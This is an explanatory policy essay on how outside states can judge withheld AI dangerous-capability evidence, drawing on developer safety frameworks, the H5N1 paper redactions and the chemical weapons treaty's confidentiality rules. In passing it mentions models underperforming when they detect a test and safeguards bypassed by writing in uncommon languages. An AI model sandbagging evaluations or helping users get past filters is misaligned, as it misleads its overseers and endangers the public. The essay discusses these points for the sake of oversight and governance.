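# How outside states can judge dangerous AI capability evidence that cannot be made public

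## What outside states need to judge, and why the evidence is withheld

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them test each new model for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power grid or making a biological weapon, and use the results to help decide how to release it and with what protections. The results also matter to other countries, because people can use a model, or a stolen copy of it, almost anywhere. Yet few countries host such companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and organisations, puts the American share of the notable models of 2024 at 64.5% and the Chinese share at 24.2%.

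A developer state is one with legal power over a frontier developer. An outside state lacks that power and relies on others for information about the developer's models. It cannot simply ask for the test records, because some of them would help a reader do the dangerous things the models were tested for.

### Thresholds and evaluations

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A dangerous capability evaluation tests how much a model can help cause serious harm. Developers combine the two in "if-then" commitments to apply certain protections if evaluations show that a model has reached the threshold.

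Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company holds back a model that reaches the "High" level of cyber capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An evaluation might have the model attack hardened software in an isolated network and record what it breaks into.

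Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, sets a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The most direct evaluation is an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with only the internet, and researchers compare the results. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, or tests of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that in one such test, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It is unclear how much closer that brings a novice to a weapon, because equipment, regulated materials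 and hands-on procedures are still obstacles, and uplift studies so far have given mixed results.

### Three judgements that need different evidence

An outside state may want to judge whether the threshold is in the right place, whether a given model has crossed it, and whether the safeguards are good enough. An arrangement can settle one of these questions and leave the state ignorant about the others, so it is unhelpful to combine them, as people often do, into the single question "is the model dangerous?"

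The right threshold depends mainly on who might attack, what stops them now, how much damage would follow and how much risk a society will accept, and only a little on the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats harm as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A billion dollars is more than the yearly output of several small island states, whose governments might reasonably want a lower figure. The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its separate threshold for novel weapons, compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. As everyday tools improve, the same model will be rated differently against a fixed baseline than against a moving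 one.

Much of this argument can take place in public. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, says that even competitors may find it in their interest to share carefully defined risk thresholds. The threat modelling behind those thresholds stays sensitive. It covers the specific ways an attacker could turn the model's help into a weapon, and whatever intelligence services know about who is trying to do so.

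Judging whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on tests, and a score alone is very weak evidence. The score will be too high if the model met the test questions during training, and too low if the testers prompted it badly or it underperforms when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that third parties gave some models better supporting software and drew out greater cyber abilities than the tests before release had measured. So the outside state needs the tasks, a sample of the model's answers, the comparison group, and some account of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

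Even with all that, an outside state could not calculate the verdict for itself. OpenAI describes the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on the totality of the evidence, and treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do. The verdict may also be that the developer is unsure. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It did not say it believed Astra met the threshold until September 1, after further evaluations. A government that had to act in mid-August would have needed to know which of those two claims it was acting on.

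Evidence about safeguards consists of records of attempts to get round the model's filters, the protections against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the monitoring of users, and the rules for who counts as a trusted customer. Testing safeguards requires leaving on the filters that are often turned off for capability tests. The findings also go out of date because attackers keep adapting, which is why Anthropic declines to guarantee its protections.

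Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes bypass safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in the training data. A state whose citizens speak such a language has good reason to ask for tests in it, since the developer may not have run them. Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

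### Three reasons for secrecy

An information hazard is true information whose spread can cause or enable harm. Bengio and colleagues report that developers publish the results of chemical and biological testing in varying detail or withhold them entirely. A researcher who runs or publishes a study of AI help with weapons may also inadvertently breach national security law, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. This legal risk is partly why researchers use harmless stand-in tasks, and it means that some of the evidence an outside state would most like to see does not exist.

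When the evidence does exist, the remedy is to remove details or limit the number of readers. A promise of secrecy is weak protection on its own, because nobody can take back a recipe once it leaks, even by punishing the leaker.

A developer can sometimes make evidence of cyber capability safe to release by waiting, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous does not become safer with time. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system widely used on servers, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. Those exploits would be excellent proof of the model's ability, but anyone who obtained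 them before the maintainers had fixed the flaws could use them to attack computers running Linux. That danger falls away after the fixes reach most machines.

Trade secrets are an easier problem, at least in principle. Much of what developers know about how a model was trained, what went wrong and how it performed on internal tests is proprietary. If this information leaks, the loss falls mainly on the company and can be estimated in money, so contracts, penalties and a reader with no stake in a rival firm can provide most of the protection needed. A government that sponsors its own national AI company has a conflict of interest here, even if it can be trusted with information about pathogens. Song and colleagues call for secure infrastructure that would let outside auditors test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate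 reasons to keep training data private, but add that withholding it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

A company may be willing to share national security information but have no right to. Governments often classify data on how states use AI in chemical and biological work. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because so much of the necessary knowledge is classified. Only a government can release such material, usually under originator control, the rule that whoever supplied classified information decides who else may receive it. Sharing it with outside states therefore requires an agreement between states.

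Anthropic's rules show the difference in practice. It publishes a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months, and may cut passages to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. When it sends the report to an external reviewer, it restores nearly everything, leaving out only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. Anthropic therefore considers a duty of confidentiality enough to let a chosen reviewer see trade secrets and hazardous passages, but such a duty does not allow it to share classified ones.

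A single transcript can fall under all three headings, in which case access follows the strictest rule. It also matters who applies the label, because outsiders would find it hard to contradict a company that files an embarrassing result under public safety. Anthropic has committed to disclose every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, and it asks its reviewers to state publicly whether they agree with the reasons.

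### What developers promise to governments

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's comes fairly close to a promise that an outside state could use. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to create novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to identifying the most worrying threat pathways, drafting recommendations for early detection and response, and sharing these with "policymakers". It does not specify which countries' policymakers, how soon, or in how much detail. Anthropic is to give at least 200 employees each Risk Report unredacted. Its list of governance commitments includes no duty to notify any government, though it covers its legal obligations in separate documents.

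The rule on external review also has a gap. Review is compulsory only when the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a public reader could not assess the conclusions. Otherwise, it depends on the company or on a request from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger a compulsory review, although biology is where one would expect the heaviest redactions on safety grounds. GovAI, a research organisation, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

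OpenAI's commitments are tied more closely to legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit requirements in California and the European Union. The framework commits the company to report incidents to the appropriate authorities where the rules require it, to consider whether other outreach is "advisable", and to draw on feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies "where appropriate". A state whose law does not reach OpenAI has no claim under these commitments. Even a large market with its own AI law is not guaranteed access to a model. The EU's AI Act binds the makers of the most powerful models, and companies that sign its Code of Practice must supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office, yet Europe lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in April 2026.

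*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks qualify the most important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. The paper concludes that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

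Their scores cover what companies wrote in 2025, before some substantial rewriting. A company may well share more than it has promised; AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, has published results from its own tests of frontier models. But companies can stop sharing what they provide voluntarily. The documents also change quickly. Anthropic's version history (2026) and the July text show five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel biological weapons. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain, but it leaves an outside state relying on a promise that the company can change.

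### Four routes, and how to test them

An outside state can get firmer grounds for judgment in four main ways. States can agree to share the sensitive data with every member of an arrangement, under a duty of secrecy. They can let a trusted intermediary, such as an international body or a testing institute, see the data and report its conclusions. A state can send a cleared representative, whom it has named and vetted and who is bound to secrecy, to read the evidence on its behalf. States can also use technical methods to check a particular claim without showing anyone the details.

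A comparison of these routes should consider what the outside state learns from each, and about which of the three judgements. A yes-or-no answer on whether a model crossed a threshold does not help a government that thinks the threshold is in the wrong place. The comparison should also cover what could leak, to whom, and whether anyone could repair the damage. Finally, it should consider who can block access, which may be the company, the developer state, or a third government whose classified data was used in the test. A route that works only while all of them are willing may fail in a crisis, when the outside state needs it most.

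The last test is whether people who cannot see the evidence have reason to believe the conclusions of those who can. Suppose a cleared representative reads the file and advises her government to restrict a model that thousands of local businesses use. The minister, the parliament and the businesses will never see the file, but they can ask who chose her, whether she was free to question the testers, and whether she could have reported that the evidence was poor.

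## Deciding which evidence can be released, shared in confidence or withheld

Much of a test file is harmless to publish. A state that treats the whole file as secret will spend its effort bargaining for material the developer could have made public, so someone has to sort the evidence before anyone chooses how to handle it.

### Thurnherr's sorting rule

At the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in 2024, participants promised to share research findings and test results "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes an explicit rule for deciding what is appropriate. It was written for the British and American government testing institutes, which had both joined the network.

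She asks whether information that would be useful to share is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance other people's AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case. If either answer is yes, they should not share it with the network for now, although an institute might still give it to a trusted ally.

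By default, the institutes should share evaluation standards (agreed views on which models to test and how), standards for estimating risk, software for running tests and definitions of an AI incident. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed evaluation methods, even though these may include the test tasks and the techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities. They should keep the results of pre-release tests from the network until the model is released, then decide case by case whether to share them. They should not give the network access to unreleased models, model weights or detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

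Thurnherr worries that early results could leak to commercial rivals or to competing states. She also worries that a company whose data is passed around may stop supplying it to an institute that has no power to demand it. Araujo, Fort and Guest, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), make a similar point about companies that do not want sensitive model data moving freely across several jurisdictions.

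### Starting from the outside state's need

Thurnherr explicitly argues from the interest of the two institutes. The benefits she lists are mostly theirs: common standards that spare their companies conflicting demands, credibility abroad, and more people to do the research. She does not list an outside state's ability to judge a particular model. If that need comes first, sorting the evidence has to begin with what judgement each item would inform and whether a less dangerous item would inform it equally well.

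The questions of commercial sensitivity and security should also be kept separate. In Thurnherr's scheme, a yes to either leads to the same refusal, although a promise of secrecy protects trade secrets much better than it protects hazardous details. Oddly, before release, the scheme treats a bare test score more strictly than the task texts and elicitation methods (ways of drawing out a model's full abilities), even though a leaked score might only help a rival company, while a leaked answer key might help someone grow a virus. Thurnherr concedes that her categories are too coarse and that results on some topics are much more sensitive than others. A biological answer key, if assessed separately, would presumably earn a yes on security, but the score would still be in the strictest class before release because it is commercially sensitive.

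Timing matters more to the recipient than to the sharer. A health ministry wants to know about a dangerous model before people can use it. Developers often cannot reverse the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Under Thurnherr's rule, the network would receive the results after the release decision had been made.

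Her fallback of sharing evidence with chosen allies helps only those allies. Araujo, Fort and Guest found that bilateral agreements between institutes were mainly among the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan.

The sharer's interest still matters, because if an institute passes on too much and the company stops cooperating, the outside state also loses its source. Thurnherr expects this constraint to weaken if the institutes gain legal power to demand information. Until then, even a scheme based on what the outside state needs requires the company's consent.

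Three outcomes would be more useful to an outside state: releasing an item to everyone, sharing it in confidence with governments, or withholding it from governments in general. Confidential sharing can have different levels, as it does at the chemical weapons treaty body. An outside state can still judge a withheld item by a narrower route, through an intermediary, a cleared representative or a technical check.

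### An invented test file, sorted

Suppose a developer has tested whether a new model meets a biological threshold, defined as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. The main test has 200 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The evidence file contains eight items. For each one, the table shows the nearest of Thurnherr's classes and how the item would be sorted by hazard and need.

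| Item | Thurnherr's nearest class | Sorting by hazard and need | Judgement it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and rationale of the threshold | Share by default | Release; share specific attack pathways in confidence | Whether the threshold is in the right place |
| Summary scores with uncertainty | Do not share before release; case by case after | Share in confidence before release; publish at release | Whether the model has crossed it |
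| List of test topics | Case by case | Release broad headings; share the full list in confidence | Whether the model has crossed it |
| Task texts and answer keys | Case by case | Withhold, apart from a redacted sample | Whether the model has crossed it |
| Elicitation methods | Case by case | Release an account of the effort; withhold exact techniques | Whether the model has crossed it |
| Transcripts | Not listed separately | Withhold | Whether the model has crossed it; whether the safeguards are good enough |
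| Safeguard test results | Not listed separately | Release success rates and languages tested; withhold working bypasses until fixed | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Model access | Do not share before release | Withhold the unfiltered model | Whether the model has crossed it; whether the safeguards are good enough |

Most of the items contain both harmless and sensitive information, and the harmless part is often larger than one would expect. McCaslin and colleagues list 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological test should disclose, including the number of questions, who wrote the answer key, whether safeguards were on, how human experts scored and how many times the testers ran the test. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and changed or dropped requirements that reviewers flagged as sensitive. Their example of a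 redacted question asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the trait and the steps, but keep the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test, so that a reader can see how demanding the task is without learning how to do it.

An outside state can mostly judge whether the threshold is well placed by using the harmless items. It can compare what the developer counts as serious harm with the capacity of its own hospitals, and object to the choice of attacker or baseline. It would still lack the sensitive threat modelling.

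It is harder to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the developer publishes a score of 68%, with a margin of error of 6 points either way. Biologists with doctorates averaged 55% and science undergraduates 40%. The developer had announced beforehand that a score below 45% would rule out the dangerous ability and that anything higher would call for more tests. The state can conclude that the score does not rule out the ability under the developer's own criterion, and that the model scored above the experts' average on these questions. That may be enough to justify precautions.

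Showing that the model has crossed the threshold isn't enough, because the questions may be the wrong ones. Suppose 60 of the 200 questions concern techniques that are useless to a weapon maker. (McCaslin and colleagues use a similar proportion, about 30%, in a specimen report.) The model got 136 questions right. If those include all 60 irrelevant ones, it answered only 76 of the 140 relevant ones correctly (54%). If they include none, it answered 136 of the 140 correctly (97%). The published score doesn't show where in this range the model falls. The developer could narrow the range at little risk by publishing a score for each topic heading, but only someone who reads the questions can check whether it has labelled the relevant ones honestly.

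A low score would be easier to judge in public. McCaslin and colleagues reason that failing an easy test is strong evidence against an ability, while passing it is only weak evidence for one. If the model had scored 30%, the state would mainly worry that the testers hadn't tried hard enough. The testers could partly address this by reporting how many hours they spent, which tools they gave the model, whether they trained it further for the task and whether they switched the safeguards off.

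Suppose the developer reports that testers spent 400 hours on the safeguards and found three ways past the filters, two of which are now fixed, and lists the languages they used. The state can see that one way past the filters remains and whether anyone tested in the language its citizens speak. After release, it could run that test itself if the developer permits it. It would need the transcripts to judge how dangerous the answers are that users could get through the remaining gap.

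When details cannot be made public, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent third party, such as a government testing institute, and print that party's statement in the report. They also warn that a report can meet their whole standard and still describe a bad test, because the standard covers only how well the developer reports the test.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

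The US government once tried to publish a finding about H5N1 bird flu while sharing its dangerous details in confidence. The virus rarely infects people or spreads between them, but by then it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two teams with US funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), the funding agency did not know how sensitive the results were until the teams had submitted their manuscripts.

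The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed the papers that autumn. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusion, that the H5N1 virus could adapt to spread among mammals, but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice on December 20, 2011, and said it was working on a way to share the missing details securely with people who had a legitimate need for them, such as watching for dangerous strains. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

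The advice was not binding, but Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government developed the promised mechanism.

Ten days after the announcement, the World Health Organization (WHO) insisted that the work must not undermine a framework its member states had adopted that year, even though the teams had obtained their samples before the framework existed. Under the framework, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits of research on them. The Congressional Research Service later explained that countries that supplied viruses might see restricted results as a breach of this bargain and become less willing to share new strains.

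In January 2012 the researchers paused their experiments to allow time for discussion. On February 16 and 17, WHO brought 22 participants to Geneva, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and the redacted papers under strict security. They then discussed who should be allowed to see the redacted details, which organisation should control access, how to deliver the details safely and whether they would stay confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up a workable system in the time available, because it would have to reach laboratories in many countries and comply with complex national and international laws.

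The participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They favoured full publication once there was a plan to explain the work to the public and a review of its safety and security.

US officials initially stood by the board's advice, but then asked both authors for revised manuscripts. The board met again in private on March 29 and 30. Members questioned the authors, heard from American and foreign experts, considered unpublished data on the virus in nature and received a classified briefing. As NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records, they voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further scientific clarification.

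The majority held that the revised papers would not allow misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data could help surveillance, and feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health. The minority thought that Fouchier's altered viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, and that his paper would directly enable misuse.

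It is hard to say how much the board changed its mind because of new facts and how much because there was no mechanism for sharing the details confidentially. Fouchier said in February that his virus spread less easily and caused milder disease than early press accounts had suggested, according to the medical news outlet MDedge. The Congressional Research Service, however, lists the practical obstacles to limited distribution among the causes of the second review, and notes that the board never said how it weighed its reasons. Board member Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, criticised the second review in a letter to the National Institutes of Health, according to *Flu Review Criticized* in The Scientist. Confidential sharing was no longer available in March, so the board had to choose between publishing the details and keeping them from the people who watch for pandemics.

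The US government accepted the recommendations on April 20, and both journals published the papers. *Nature*'s editors decided they would no longer consider redacting key details or limiting them to selected readers, so the controlled-access plan lost one of the journals it depended on.

### What had to exist beforehand

The Geneva meeting did provide one kind of confidential access, and within two months of the American announcement, 22 people from several countries had read the full papers under guard. But nobody could improvise a lasting system for getting the details to laboratories around the world, with rules for admission and a body whose decisions those laboratories would accept.

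The law was another obstacle. The Congressional Research Service explains that US export controls exempt fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and share. If the government requires a security review before publication, the exemption no longer applies. Sending the details abroad, or showing them to a foreign scientist inside the United States, may then require a licence. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) notes that the controls do not limit communication among US citizens within the country, so they would not have kept the details secret at home either. An arrangement for sharing AI evidence would need licences or an exemption in place before any files were sent.

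The board also concluded that reviewers should identify dangerous findings early in the research, well before a manuscript is ready to print. For an AI developer, this means deciding what to release, share in confidence or withhold while designing the test. If testers keep hazardous details out of the summary and put them in an annex, nobody has to redact a finished report under pressure.

The board reversed its position more than three months after the redaction plan was announced. OpenAI gave its verdict on Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. States that start negotiating access rules after such a warning will probably finish too late.

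In 2012, both sides thought controlled access would be needed in the future, and the board urged the government to quickly set up a mechanism for it. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) found that US rules on sharing such information were still fragmented.

A smaller working version appeared in 2025. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a study in which researchers used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that they evaded screening by companies that make DNA to order. The team worked confidentially with partners for ten months on tests and fixes, and delayed publication until the fixes were widely used. When the paper came out in *Science*, the hazardous data and code went to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. Scientists who want them must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each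 request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and Microsoft provided an endowment to keep the programme running.

The administrative problem that the Geneva meeting could not solve has been solved for one study, whose owner wanted to share it and could pay. This account comes from Microsoft itself. The scheme serves individual scientists, and a government that wanted to judge a rival state's model would be a much less welcome applicant.

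### Signs of over-classification, and remedies

Whoever decides which evidence to release has reasons to keep too much of it secret. People will blame an official for a leak but seldom notice a needless redaction, and a company may have something to hide. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

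An outside state can spot some warning signs without seeing the redacted material. One is that the developer withholds facts that specialists consider safe to release, such as how many questions the test had or whether the filters were on. The state can check for this using the list by McCaslin and colleagues. Another is that the developer describes the reassuring tests in full but gives the worrying one only a sentence. A developer can also mislead by reporting only results from a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past them.

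Another sign the Geneva participants relied on was that experts could fill in the gaps themselves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many biological thresholds concern novices, who may lack a detail that any virologist could supply. The Congressional Research Service notes that people without the skill to do the original research might still be able to copy it from a published method.

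Written reasons make these signs easier to test. For each withheld item, the developer or government could state what harm the detail would enable, who could cause it, and why a smaller cut would not be enough. The biosecurity board's test is a good starting point. It favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant, near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. Anthropic's promise to justify its redactions briefly is a step in this direction, but a justification as brief as "public safety" could satisfy it. The board also published its vote and the minority's reasons, so outsiders knew that a third of the voting members thought Fouchier's paper directly dangerous, which the recommendation alone would not have shown.

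Expiry dates should depend on the reason for secrecy. Commercial secrecy over a test score can often end when the model goes on sale. Thurnherr in effect proposes this by relaxing the rule for results after deployment. Secrecy over a software flaw can end once the fix is widespread. For a pathogen method, the date should trigger a review, not automatic release. Somebody must still be there to conduct that review, and the IBBIS arrangement provides for a successor if IBBIS closes. It also provides for lifting restrictions when risks subside.

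Reasons and dates are of little use if only the body that set them can check them. In March 2012 the US government ordered its agencies to review the research they funded for dangerous applications. The National Institutes of Health looked at 785 projects and put 10 in the category of concern, so a review need not flag every project, but outsiders had no way to know whether those were the right ten. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes the biologist Richard Ebright calling the lack of independent oversight "a very big weakness" of the policy.

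Who reviews the evidence can also affect the decision. An American biosecurity board voted unanimously for redaction, but weeks later an international meeting that included the researchers and countries facing the virus agreed that redaction wouldn't work. Both groups had a stake in the outcome. A panel for AI evidence would need security specialists and people from states that depend on the findings, and every member would need access to the unredacted file. The members would probably disagree more often than either group did in 2012. If they split over a biological detail, they could publish the vote and leave the detail for a later panel to reconsider.

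## Sharing classified data with every member state: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The plan to restrict the bird flu papers failed partly because nobody had a system for passing confidential details to many countries. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had one since 1997. Each member government reports on its chemical sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the other members have a right to see the reports, even classified ones. The treaty had 193 members in 2018 (OPCW, 2018).

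The negotiators knew that secrecy would be a problem. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) described a widely shared view that no arms control agreement had ever put so much confidential information at risk. The main Western chemical industry associations supported the treaty in principle but insisted on protection for business secrets. Some developing countries cited national security when they resisted intrusive checks, and the US administration had doubts about inspections that a state could never refuse. AI companies and the governments that host them would probably raise much the same objections.

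### What members have to share

The treaty's secrecy rules are in OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. The Policy on Confidentiality, which OPCW (2017) revised, turns the Annex into working procedures for the Secretariat (the organisation's staff) and the Director-General who runs it.

Under the Annex, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time, and it must specify as precisely as possible what a state has to let it see. Inspectors may not record information they find by accident if it is unrelated to compliance. These rules protect the state supplying the information. They probably also help the states receiving it, because a government that has accepted a precise list in advance will find it harder to dispute each item when the report is due.

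The Annex also requires that members routinely receive the data they need to be assured that the others are complying. This includes each state's initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the treaty says all members should get. Under the OPCW's policy, a state may mark its declaration as confidential, but it can't use the marking to stop this distribution or to conceal a violation. Nuclear inspectors work under nearly the opposite rule. Greco notes that their model agreement bars them from passing what they learn to any state.

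### The label and the list of readers

Confidential information falls into three levels, based on how much a leak would harm the treaty, a member state, or one of that state's companies or citizens.

| Level | Damage from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW RESTRICTED | Some harm to their interests | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters |
| OPCW PROTECTED | Possible substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes; inspection reports |
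| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis; site plans; detailed customer lists |

A state chooses the classification level for whatever it supplies, and can give its declarations any of the three levels. If it sends unlabelled information that appears confidential, the Director-General applies a provisional level and consults the state. Staff who write a document give it a provisional level at least as strict as that of their most sensitive source, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

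A document's classification level determines how people must handle it, not who may read it. The OPCW's policy explicitly requires that even HIGHLY PROTECTED information go to all members if the treaty entitles them to it. Under originator control, by contrast, the government that supplied a secret also chooses who may read it. A member that exaggerates the sensitivity of its declaration makes the document harder for other governments to handle, but doesn't stop them from reading it.

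Access to everything else depends on need-to-know. Nobody in the Secretariat or the governing bodies is entitled to confidential material because of their rank. Staff see only what their job descriptions require, and they need written authorisation, case by case, for material at the highest classification level. The policy treats each member state as having an "unquestionable need to know" the data on compliance. If a state wants other confidential information, for instance to settle a dispute, the Director-General or one designated senior official must confirm that it needs the material and get the agreement of the state concerned.

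The public sees much less than member states do. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state that supplied the information sets an end date, and nobody can lower or remove it without that state's written consent. Removing it does not automatically make the document public, because release outside the organisation and its member governments is a separate decision. Since 2024, even unclassified papers have been marked OPCW OFFICIAL (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*).

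Confidential papers may sometimes have to go to an outside body such as the UN Security Council. They can be released if the state they concern requests it or consents. Otherwise one of the two governing bodies decides, either the Conference, in which all members sit, or the Executive Council. The Director-General must still seek the state's written consent, which the state may not withhold to escape its treaty duties. He can also propose to lend the papers for a fixed period, or only to show them on a screen during a meeting.

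### One declaration from plant to foreign capital

Suppose a government has to declare a plant that makes a chemical covered by the treaty. Its national authority, the office that handles the convention at home, compiles the declaration and marks it OPCW PROTECTED. A supplement to the OPCW's handbook for national authorities describes the next steps (OPCW 2008), though the practical details may have changed since.

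An accredited representative made an appointment and brought the document to a particular room at the headquarters. Two members of the Declarations Branch checked the representative's identity card, took the document and signed a receipt. The handbook told governments not to send classified papers by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax, because the Secretariat could not guarantee that nobody had read them on the way.

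Inside the building, the responsible unit evaluates and registers the document. As far as verification allows, staff store the information under a code so that a reader cannot tell directly which plant it describes. OPCW policy requires a record of who has had access and when. Copying a HIGHLY PROTECTED document normally requires the consent of a senior official other than the person making the copy, and every copy gets a number.

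OPCW's Annex requires that the declaring state get at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its territory. The rule does not give the state a veto. Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The Annex separately forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no end date.

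When a second member state wants the declaration, the Secretariat doesn't have to ask the first state's permission or decide whether the second should see it. Under the 2008 procedure, it sent the second state's mission a fax saying that "a document" was ready, leaving out the title if that was confidential too. The ambassador to the OPCW or an alternate then collected it, again in front of two staff. Anyone else collecting it needed a letter from the ambassador. For confidential papers that the governing bodies were to discuss, each member got one copy. The Secretariat offered two collection times on different days, then a third for members who had missed both.

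The second government then holds the document and must protect it at least as well as its own secrets of a comparable grade. It may use the contents only for purposes connected with the treaty. If the organisation asks, the government must explain how it handles the information and name the people who received it.

Before confidential papers go to an outside organisation, the Director-General must confirm that it can protect them. The policy requires no such check for a member state, which gets the compliance data by right and answers questions later. A member with weak security therefore receives the same declarations as one with strong security. Equal access depends on sharing without this check, but a spy who wants a declaration can then target the member that guards it worst.

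### What happens after a leak

Any member state can allege a breach by writing to the Director-General, who must then investigate. He must also act without a complaint if known facts make it reasonable to believe that someone has broken the rules. An unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach regardless of intent or consequences. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation even if no information is disclosed.

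The investigation starts with a preliminary review of whether there is enough evidence to pursue the allegation. If there isn't, the Director-General may close the case. If there is, and a state's interests are affected, he tells the Executive Council. During the investigation, he can suspend a suspected employee, stop their pay or cut off their access. If the investigation is not finished within three months, everyone entitled to the full report, except the suspects, should get a progress report that explains the delay.

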